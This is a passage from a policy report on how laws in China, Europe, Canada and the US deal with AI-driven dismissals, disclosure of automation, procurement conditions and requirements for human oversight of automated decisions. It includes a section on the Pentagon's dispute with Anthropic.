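The test also gives firms a reason to keep quiet. An employer that attributes a dismissal to AI gives the worker an argument that has succeeded in Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou. If the employer doesn't mention AI, the worker has to find the connection. This may partly explain why so few cases are on record. Zhejiang Daily's *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”* (2026) found 12 disputes over AI replacement in China's online database of judgments, whereas Hangzhou alone handled 12,359 labour disputes of all kinds in 2025. The database is incomplete and leaves out settlements, so the true number of AI disputes must be higher, by an unknown amount.

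### Where automation is a good enough reason

Italian law allows an employer to dismiss a worker for an objective reason connected with production or the organisation of work. Italy's highest court ruled in 2016 that the employer need not be in financial difficulty, and that a reorganisation to raise efficiency or profit can be enough. Courts check that the reorganisation is genuine, that it is the reason for the particular dismissal, and that the firm had no other suitable post, but not whether the firm could have foreseen the technology.

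In November 2025 a court in Rome applied these rules to a graphic designer at a cybersecurity company and upheld the dismissal. The company was in financial trouble, had concentrated on its main business, and had turned to AI tools for some of the design work. Wei, who did the same job in Guangzhou, won the case there. Wei's employer still wanted designers, while the Rome company largely did not, and AI was only part of the reason for the dismissal in Rome. But the Chinese argument that the employer chose the technology would have done little to help the designer in Rome, because Italian law expects employers to make such choices.

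Spain's Workers' Statute expressly allows dismissal for technical causes, including changes in the tools or means of production, with severance of 20 days' pay per year of service, up to a year's pay. If the employer cannot justify the dismissal, severance rises to 33 days' pay per year of service, up to two years' pay. The employer can usually choose to pay this instead of taking the worker back.

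In 2019 a Spanish court in Las Palmas nonetheless ruled against a hotel group that had dismissed an administrative employee after a program took over her work chasing unpaid bills. The judge thought the right to work would lose much of its content if automation counted as a technical cause whenever it made a firm more competitive. The ruling came from a court of first instance, and the statute still lists technical change as a valid ground for dismissal. A Spanish firm has to show that the change justified the dismissal, which is considerably easier than showing that the change was outside its control.

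In every US state except Montana, a private employer can generally dismiss a worker without giving a reason, provided that it does not discriminate, retaliate or breach a contract. An Ohio electricity supplier with 200 call handlers at one site could dismiss 150 of them because it had bought a voice agent, and say so openly. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act would require 60 days' notice, because the cut is large and the supplier has at least 100 employees. Federal law would not require severance, and the supplier would not have to consider transferring the workers.

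### Making firms state the cause

American legislators have therefore turned to disclosure requirements. New York's own WARN law requires employers with at least 50 full-time staff to give 90 days' notice. Since March 2025, employers have had to state on the notice form whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the job losses and, if so, specify the technology, such as AI or robots.

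By early 2026 about 160 companies had filed notices since the question appeared, among them Amazon and Goldman Sachs. None had ticked the box.

Employers had meanwhile been much more forthcoming in public. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoff announcements, counted about 55,000 US job cuts in 2025 for which employers cited AI, slightly under 5% of all the cuts it recorded. If the New York filers had resembled employers nationally, a handful of them should have ticked the box. Zero is possible, since aggregate employment data show little displacement so far and the two counts cover different firms, but it is still suspicious.

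Amazon's 2025 job cuts show how hard it can be to identify the cause of a layoff. In June, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that AI would probably shrink the company's office workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts that October, he attributed them to the company's culture and its excess layers of management, and said AI was not really driving the cuts yet. Both statements may be true, since a firm can remove managers now partly because it expects to need fewer of them in two years. A form that requires a reason for the layoffs has no good place to record that expectation.

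Firms have other reasons to leave the box empty. A tick goes on a public record that journalists read, and the remaining staff can see from it what may happen to them. Lawyers tend to advise saying no more than a form requires. Outsiders would also struggle to prove a blank answer wrong, because the evidence is in internal plans and budgets.

Employers have the opposite incentive when they address investors. "We are replacing staff with AI" sounds better than "we hired too many people" or "sales are weak", and the claim carries little legal risk where the law requires no reason for dismissal. Some of the 55,000 cuts were probably attributed to AI for this reason. A Chinese employer that made the same claim would be giving evidence to its former employees. The number of layoffs blamed on AI therefore depends heavily on whom the employer is addressing, and neither New York's zero nor the national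 count is a good measure of how many workers AI has replaced.

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill with broader reporting requirements, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill because of it. The vacancy figure would be the most valuable, because it would cover the insurer's unfilled vacancy, which falls outside both dismissal law and mass-layoff notices.

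The bill went to the Senate's labour committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Even if enacted, it would depend on firms' own accounts of why they cut jobs, as New York's form does. Regular reporting might help somewhat, because a company that reported no effect from AI for eight quarters while its support staff fell by half would have to explain the pattern. Legislators could also ask for facts that are harder to distort, such as which systems a firm introduced in the year before a layoff and which teams used them.

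None of these rules gives workers a say over what the software does once it is in place. Zhou, for example, checked a model's answers before users relied on them. The Hangzhou court ordered his employer to compensate him for ending his contract, but dismissal law gave it no basis for ordering the company to have a person check those answers. Chinese law allows an unlawfully dismissed worker to ask for the job back instead of the money. If Zhou had done so and won, he would have recovered his salary and title, but the company could still have decided how much of the model's output he saw and whether to act on his corrections.

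## Conditions in public contracts

Before signing a contract, a customer can require that a person check the AI's answers, something a dismissal court cannot order. Public bodies in the EU spend roughly 14% of GDP on goods, services and building work, so a condition that enough of them adopt can change how firms use AI without a new statute.

### From tender to termination

Suppose a town council wants to hire a firm to run its telephone hotline for heating grants, and an electricity supplier with 200 call handlers wants the contract. The council wants callers to be able to reach a person who can correct a wrong decision, and it has six opportunities to require this.

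The earliest condition is the tender requirement, a minimum that every bidder must meet. If the council requires that callers can speak to a human adviser within two minutes of asking, it must reject a bidder that offers only a voice agent, however low its price.

The council can instead make human staffing an award criterion, which earns a bidder points, but those points may not make up for a higher price. For example, the council might give 70 points for price, 10 for human advisers and 20 for everything else. It scores price by dividing the lowest bid by the bidder's own and multiplying by 70. A rival offers an almost fully automated hotline for €1 million and gets all 70 points. The supplier offers a hotline with human advisers for €1.2 million and gets 58.3. If they tie on everything else, the rival wins by 1.7 points even when the supplier earns all 10 points for its advisers and the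 rival earns none.

Once the council has picked a winner, it needs a contract clause that turns the promises in the bid into obligations. If the clause says only that "the service is subject to human oversight", a supplier can comply by having somebody glance at a dashboard. Compliance is harder to fake if the clause lets advisers reverse any refusal without asking a manager and requires the supplier to report each month how often they do.

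The council can run an acceptance test with its own sample calls before it starts paying. It should keep those calls secret so that the supplier can't tune the voice agent to pass. After the launch, an audit right lets the council inspect call logs and staffing records. It needs this right because staffing may fall after the test, for example from 50 advisers to 12 by the summer.

A council can credibly threaten to end the contract over a breach found in an audit only if another firm can take over the hotline and its data. If the council cannot answer its phones without the supplier, it will probably tolerate a breach such as having only 12 advisers.

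### The US federal memoranda

Conditions like these can bind the council on how its own officers use AI to rank grant applications, set standards for the ranking software it buys, or restrict how the supplier uses AI on its own staff and in running the hotline. Governments have written a great deal about their own use of AI and the products they buy, but very little about how suppliers use AI in their own workplaces.

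On 3 April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued one memorandum on how agencies use AI and another on how they buy it.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers federal agencies' own use of AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's rights, safety or access to public services. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including deciding who keeps a benefit, assessing the risk an individual poses to the police, and hiring, paying, promoting or dismissing federal employees. An official who thinks a use on the list is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

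OMB applies the label with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot avoid it by having a person sign off on the output. But if a caseworker reads the software's score and then writes her own decision, the agency can argue that the label does not apply because her judgement was the "principal basis" and the score only an input. Whether her judgement was the principal basis depends largely on how often she departs from the score, which OMB does not require agencies to measure.

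For high-impact AI, agencies must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor results, train operators, provide human oversight, offer people a review or appeal, and collect feedback. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies must provide oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe. OMB sets no minimum time per case and does not specify that the overseer must have the power to reverse the outcome. Agencies must give affected people access to a timely human review only "when appropriate".

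Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not meet them. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after concluding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it annually. The agency must publish a summary. These are reasonable safeguards against casual waivers, but the officer who grants the waivers is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

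OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers purchases and follows the steps of the hotline contract fairly closely. Where practicable, agencies must tell bidders if they expect a high-impact use, and must test the products on offer. Their contracts must let them check performance regularly, for example every quarter, using test data that the vendor cannot see, and must make it affordable to change vendors. OMB also encourages agencies to make vendors restore the previous version if a new one performs badly. The memorandum applies to tenders issued from 30 September 2025 and to renewals after that date. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which requires the language models that agencies buy to meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

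M-25-22 does not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally in carrying out the work. Agencies must consider whether any contracts should require suppliers to disclose such use, and they need privacy terms when a contractor's AI handles personal data held for the government. If the electricity supplier ran a federal hotline under a contract that required only that calls be answered, it could replace its advisers with a voice agent without breaching either of OMB's two memoranda, as long as it followed the privacy terms.

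### Canada's impact levels and the EU's model clauses

Canada requires more human involvement for higher-risk automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into use. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on measures that reduce it. The score places the system on a level from 1 to 4. The system may decide alone at levels 1 and 2, but at levels 3 and 4 a person must make the final decision and the department must define when people intervene. Level 3 systems also need approval from the department's most senior official, and level 4 systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

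Outside experts must review any system at level 2 or above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive also applies when a system only assists an officer who makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by adding a nominal reviewer.

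A department can reduce its risk score by 15% by earning at least 80% of the available mitigation points. Level 3 begins above 50%, so a system that scores 55% for risk can drop to level 2, where no person has to make the final decision. Supporters could argue that a department should face lighter duties if it has tested its data and consulted the people affected. But the department reports on its own precautions, and neither testing nor consultation gives an applicant a person who can reverse a mistake.

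In the EU, a community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model contract clauses for AI in 2023 and updated them in March 2025 to match the AI Act. The full version is for high-risk systems, and a lighter one is for the rest. Under the full version, the supplier must manage risks, keep logs, provide documentation, build the system so that the buyer's staff can oversee it, and submit to audits. Use of the clauses is voluntary, and buyers attach them to an ordinary contract because they don't cover price, delivery, acceptance or liability.

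Unlike the Canadian rules, which determine who makes the decision, the European clauses set out what the supplier must deliver. A council could therefore use the clauses to buy software with a good override function and still not give its officers time to use it.

### The supplier's own workplace

Procurement law partly explains why so few conditions cover suppliers' own staff. In the EU, a condition must relate to the subject matter of the contract. A council can require human advisers on its heating-grant hotline, but it cannot require its electricity supplier to keep people answering household customers' calls. In the US, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Wisconsin could not refuse to buy from firms that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was acting as a regulator, not a purchaser. A state that refused to buy from firms that replaced staff with AI might face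 a similar objection.

Governments have mostly asked suppliers to disclose their use of AI. California requires firms that bid for state contracts to report any generative AI in the goods or services they offer, and the state can reject bids it considers too risky. Since 2024, British government guidance has suggested questions for buyers to ask suppliers about their use of AI in writing bids and delivering services. The answers help buyers but don't oblige suppliers to keep their workers.

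Rules in force that forbid contractors outright to replace their staff with AI are hard to find anywhere. New York came fairly close to regulating how contractors use AI, but its aim was to protect the public's access to human review, not the contractors' jobs.

### New York's law on AI in public agencies

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's LOADinG Act in December 2024. The act originally barred state agencies, and anyone acting on their behalf, from using an automated system in decisions affecting benefits, rights or safety without continuing human review. Agencies also could not buy a system for such decisions that lacked this review. Reviewers had to be trained on the system, understand its limits and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to meaningful oversight, although the act's definition of reviewers did not mention the time they need.

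On 14 February 2025 Hochul signed amendments that removed these rules, along with the duty to assess a system's impact, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. PEF (2025), a union of state employees, reported that she had said changes were necessary to regulate the systems "appropriately". That December she signed an expansion that restored the impact assessments and some of the human review, but in February 2026 she signed the repeal of both. Neither version had taken effect before it was removed, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*.

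The legislature kept most of the job protections. Under the law, the use of AI may not cause an employee to lose a job, regular hours, pay or benefits, and agencies may not transfer employees' existing duties to an AI system. The legislature dropped an early ban on giving AI future duties, but it extended the other protections from state agencies to schools, public universities and local governments. The protections expire on 1 July 2028 under the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026).

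New York's LOADinG Act protects only public employees. A county that answers its own benefits hotline cannot hand the calls to a voice agent, but if the county has already outsourced the hotline, the contractor can automate every call and dismiss its staff.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the law's job protections, argues that they prevent almost any productivity gain from AI. The ban on transferring duties applies even when nobody loses a job, and the legislature left "displacement" undefined, so agencies may avoid AI in any work that employees now do. But the law covers only AI systems that directly affect the public, and the institute concedes that a drafting assistant might not count as such a system if an employee remains responsible for the final text.

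If courts accept that narrower reading, an agency could have software draft every benefits decision and caseworkers approve the drafts. The caseworkers would keep their jobs, salaries and union membership, but since February 2026 the LOADinG Act has not required that they be able to change the outcome.

A New York Senate bill would require public employers to notify unions at least 12 months before they begin to buy or deploy AI, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S10025* (2026). This would give staff a say before a contract exists, when the plan is easiest to change, but a year is a long delay for an agency that wants a modest tool.

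### What the records reveal

The easiest evidence of compliance to find is in public inventories. US federal agencies disclosed roughly 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to the Manhattan Institute. Some of that growth may come from better reporting. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined.

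An inventory also doesn't show whether anybody oversees the systems it lists. Under the rules that M-25-21 replaced, agencies got up to an extra year to add safeguards to roughly 200 uses that affected people's rights or safety. OMB now requires agencies to publish their waivers, but M-25-21 does not require them to publish a list of systems they shut down for non-compliance. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the April 2026 deadline forced any agency to stop using a tool.

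Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, listed more than 400 systems, but departments had released only a few dozen impact assessments. Many of these systems probably need no assessment because they make no decisions about people, so the gap warrants a closer look but does not prove a breach.

When New York's comptroller reviewed the state's oversight of AI in April 2025, more than a year after its policy on acceptable uses of AI took effect, the state still had no working inventory of its AI systems and no process for monitoring whether agencies followed the policy's human oversight requirements. It has since published an inventory. The Manhattan Institute found no formal disputes under the LOADinG Act, though such cases often stay private for a year or more. In September 2025, a union in Nassau County filed a charge alleging that the district attorney's office had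 reduced union members' overtime by automating data entry. The union had to rely on collective bargaining law because the Act did not yet cover counties.

There are few public examples of an agency ending a contract because a supplier broke an AI condition. In the best-known recent case of a contract ending over AI terms, the supplier had imposed the conditions and the government refused them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

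Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The first prohibition worked much like a human oversight mandate for lethal force, but written by a private company. OMB's oversight rules do not apply to national security systems. The Pentagon has its own directive on human judgement in the use of weapons, but it can rewrite that directive on its own, whereas changing a contract normally requires both sides to agree.

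In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

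The designation restricted defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, which goes beyond a customer's freedom to take its own business elsewhere. The department relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled in opposite ways.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one of two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute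 could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The majority's concern is understandable, because a commander cannot plan around a tool that may refuse a task. But the Pentagon knew about the restrictions and could have bought a different model. It is harder to decide whether a government may also limit a supplier's other business because the supplier insisted on terms the government disliked.

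On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect after the September decision. Anthropic argues in its petition that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has an interest in that argument, but if the ruling stands, other suppliers will have good reason to drop their own limits on military use before negotiations begin.

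### Who escapes, who pays and who can repeal

A firm with many other customers can decline public work if it finds the terms too burdensome, or apply them only to the public contract. The electricity supplier might keep 30 human advisers for the council's hotline and automate every other call it receives. The council would get the service it paid for, but the jobs of the other 170 call handlers would be no more secure.

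Documentation and testing burden small suppliers most, because they cost about the same for a small contract as for a large one. If the paperwork for one system costs €40,000, it takes up 40% of a €100,000 contract but 0.4% of a €10 million one. Complex rules add to the burden. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors can struggle to navigate AI guidance layered on top of ordinary procurement rules. OMB's terms against dependence on one vendor help small firms somewhat by making it easier for a newcomer to take over a contract, but the newcomer must still pay for the paperwork.

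Conditions that rest on an executive memorandum can also disappear quickly. The Biden administration issued OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it about a year later with M-25-21, which kept much of it. The new memorandum merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into a single "high-impact" category, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains, and kept the testing, monitoring and human oversight. But it dropped the duties to notify people whom an AI-assisted decision had harmed and to let people opt out in favour of a human. People who don't know that software contributed to a refusal are unlikely to ask for the human review that OMB kept.

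A condition written into statute can still be repealed. In New York, the same governor twice signed human review requirements into law and signed their repeal both times. A clause in a signed contract can outlast a statute or other government rule, because a new government normally cannot rewrite the contract alone. But the clause lasts only until the contract ends or comes up for renewal.

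## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Human oversight mandates in statutes, unlike procurement conditions, bind even firms that sell nothing to the state. They differ in which decisions they cover, what the human decision-maker must be able to do, who must ensure that the decision-maker can do it, and what the people affected can demand.

Suppose a firm advertises one job and receives 1,000 applications. Software scores the CVs and rejects 900 of them. A recruiter reads the other 100, interviews eight people and hires one. The firm can truthfully say that a person chose the new employee, but no person decided to reject the 900.

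### The GDPR and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example, so the 900 rejections fall within the article. The employer is responsible for complying because it decided why and how to process the applicants' data.

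Article 22 allows a firm to let software decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. An applicant may therefore reach a human only by asking after being rejected.

The employer would probably argue that the filter is necessary for a contract. In their guidelines on Article 22, the EU's data protection authorities accept that a firm with tens of thousands of applications may have no practical way to draw up a shortlist without automatic sifting. That argument is much weaker with 1,000 applications, because one recruiter could read all the CVs in 50 hours at three minutes each.

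The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a bigger gap. A study for the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) found that most current algorithmic management tools assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions, though they often make work more intense. On a literal reading, Article 22 covers none of these tools, because a person approves the result. Two European courts have made that reading hard to defend.

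In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan, and lenders use the score when deciding whether to lend. After a lender turned down a loan applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the weightings as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

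The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, applicants could not get an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

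An employer that buys candidate scores from an assessment company is in much the same position as the lender. The court did not define "strongly". A recruiter who rejects everyone below 60 points surely draws strongly on the score, while one who reads every CV and uses the score to break ties probably doesn't. National courts will have to decide the cases in between.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud, and said that a specialist team in Kraków had made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court concluded that the human intervention was little more than a symbolic act, because Uber had not explained the team's qualifications and knowledge and the drivers had had no chance to be heard. It ordered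 Uber to give the drivers information about the automated decisions, and Ola to disclose the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used in allocating rides.

The employer with 1,000 applicants might respond to these rulings by having a recruiter look over the 900 rejected names and confirm the rejections. If this took ten minutes, each applicant would get two-thirds of a second, which the Amsterdam judges would almost certainly call symbolic. They would probably accept a recruiter who reads the CVs near the cut-off, knows what the software tends to miss and regularly reverses its rejections, at least for the CVs that recruiter reads.

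A person who wants to contest a decision also needs to know how the firm reached it. A mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must weigh that claim.

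The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, that would make some of this harder. One would let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, so the argument that a recruiter could read 1,000 CVs in 50 hours would carry little weight. Another would make it easier to refuse requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Turki also describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which concludes that the proposal would weaken the data rights of all EU workers. The institute has an interest in the issue as part of the trade union movement, but a driver who wants data as evidence for a dismissal claim would plainly risk a refusal.

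### The AI Act: one firm designs, another staffs

The AI Act is primarily a product safety law, as Baker McKenzie's *European Union* points out. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and software used to decide on promotion or dismissal, to monitor and evaluate performance, or to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits.

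A provider may argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as sorting files by date. The provider can't use that argument if the system profiles people, as a program that scores CVs does.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer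 must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work.

Article 26 does not mention time, although "support" might include it. The vendor of the CV filter could build a good override function, and the employer could train a recruiter to use it but give her only 15 minutes a day to do so. Or the employer could give her plenty of time, but the software might show only that an applicant scored 43, without the reasons, leaving her very little to review.

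A company may not let AI make a final hiring decision without a qualified human involved, according to The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026). That is stricter than the two articles, neither of which requires a person to decide every case. Under them, the employer could have a trained recruiter monitor the filter, check a sample of rejections and step in when something looks wrong, and still no person would read most of the 900.

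The deployer must tell the applicants that it is using a high-risk system. Under Article 86, anyone seriously affected by a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but cannot demand a new decision. A Commission study from March 2025 recognised that the AI Act does not establish specific rights for workers, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management*.

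EU legislators have postponed the high-risk duties for hiring and staff management to December 2027. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) reports that, under changes agreed in May 2026, machinery and its AI safety components are also no longer directly subject to the high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the EU's machinery law. The paper describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague on foot. Without a record of why it failed, neither the driver nor a safety representative can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

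### Platform workers have the firmest rules

The Platform Work Directive covers systems that take or *support* decisions with a significant effect on people who work through a platform, including the self-employed. A platform therefore cannot avoid the directive by putting a person at the end of an automated process, as a firm might try to do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any decision that causes equivalent harm. For other significant decisions, such as pay for a particular job, software may decide first, and the worker can ask for an explanation and a human review. The platform must employ enough people to oversee its systems and give them the competence, training and authority to override them. It may not dismiss or discipline these employees for overriding the systems.

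A worker who loses an account must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. If the platform finds that it infringed the worker's rights, it must correct the decision or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

These rights are most useful after a visible event, such as a suspension. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on online marketplaces such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who remain listed for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. Search rankings and ratings influence who is offered jobs. The directive covers systems that affect access to work, but a freelancer whose ranking has dropped gets no letter and may blame a quiet season.

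On 2 December 2026, the deadline for writing the directive into national law, the Commission was still urging EU countries to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch had called on governments to adopt the necessary laws urgently, in *EU* (2026). The delay harms workers because they generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has passed a law. Susanna Salovaara, who directs FinUnions, the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, thinks the directive was promising but fears that national versions will have little practical effect, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026).

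### The Quality Jobs Act

As of 5 December 2026, the Commission had not published its proposal for a Quality Jobs Act, which may extend some of these rights to ordinary employees. The proposal was due on 15 December, according to Finunions' *Euroopassa tarvitaan panostuksia työn laatuun* (2026).

The Commission has announced its aims for algorithmic management but no rules. It wants to make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The proposal might be a single directive or several instruments (Angene, *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, August 2026). Parts of it may not be law. In July, unions complained that the Commission's options often included non-legislative measures, which they thought would change little, according to industriAll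 Europe.

The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution of 17 December, is much more specific. It calls for a directive under which a human would always take decisions on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes and discipline. The Commission does not have to follow the resolution. If it did, the employer with 1,000 applicants could not be sure from Parliament's wording whether rejecting a CV is a decision on hiring or only a preliminary step.

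The European Trade Union Confederation's *Quality Jobs Act* (2025), a set of demands, calls for workers to have the right to "challenge and overturn" AI decisions. Taken literally, this would let workers cancel their own bad performance ratings, which legislators are unlikely to accept. Aloisi and De Stefano propose a more workable version, with an enforceable right to independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. Independence matters because a manager who set a sales target with the software's help is a poor judge of whether the target was fair.

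Some lawyers would rather prohibit certain practices than have a person approve them. *Regulating AI at Work* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) sets out eight policy options, beginning with bans on some forms of monitoring and tighter limits on the legal grounds for processing workers' data. Prohibition has an advantage for software that, for example, tries to infer from an employee's messages whether she is about to join a union, because human review would not make that practice any more acceptable.

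Workers also need to know which systems their employers use. According to Demokraatti, the ETUC has cited a Eurobarometer poll in which 62% of respondents knew that their employer used digital technology to manage work, but only 18% had received a detailed explanation. The poll covered digital management in general, not only AI.

Algorithmic management is one of five subjects in the planned act, and unions may fight harder for one of the others. On 1 December, 800 workers rallied in front of the Commission's headquarters. The EFBWW, the European building workers' federation, reported demands about subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections, but none about AI. The federations behind the rally said they would judge the proposal by its rules on subcontracting and labour agencies.

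Parliament and the EU's governments must still agree on whatever the Commission proposes. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and countries had until December 2026 to apply it. At the same pace, a directive proposed in December 2026 would take effect in workplaces at the end of 2031.

### American states

No general federal law gives American workers a right to a human decision. States have written their own rules, which differ from the European ones. In California, for example, a firm can often avoid the rules by involving a human in the decision.

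The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as jobs, pay, housing, loans and healthcare. They do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This is close to meaningful oversight, but the agency set no minimum time per case, and the person may accept the output every time. An earlier draft also covered technology that only helped a person decide, but the agency dropped that part after businesses objected.

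A business without such a person must tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and let them opt out. From January 2027 these duties apply to existing systems at larger companies and those that trade heavily in personal data. A business need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. An employer also need not offer it in hiring if the employer uses the technology only to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

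California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, sets a much stricter rule for health insurance. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or reduce treatment on the ground that it is not medically necessary. The professional must be competent to judge the particular clinical question and must consider the patient's own records. The insurer is responsible for meeting these requirements. Patients can appeal to the insurer and then request an independent medical review. Software may still approve treatment by itself.

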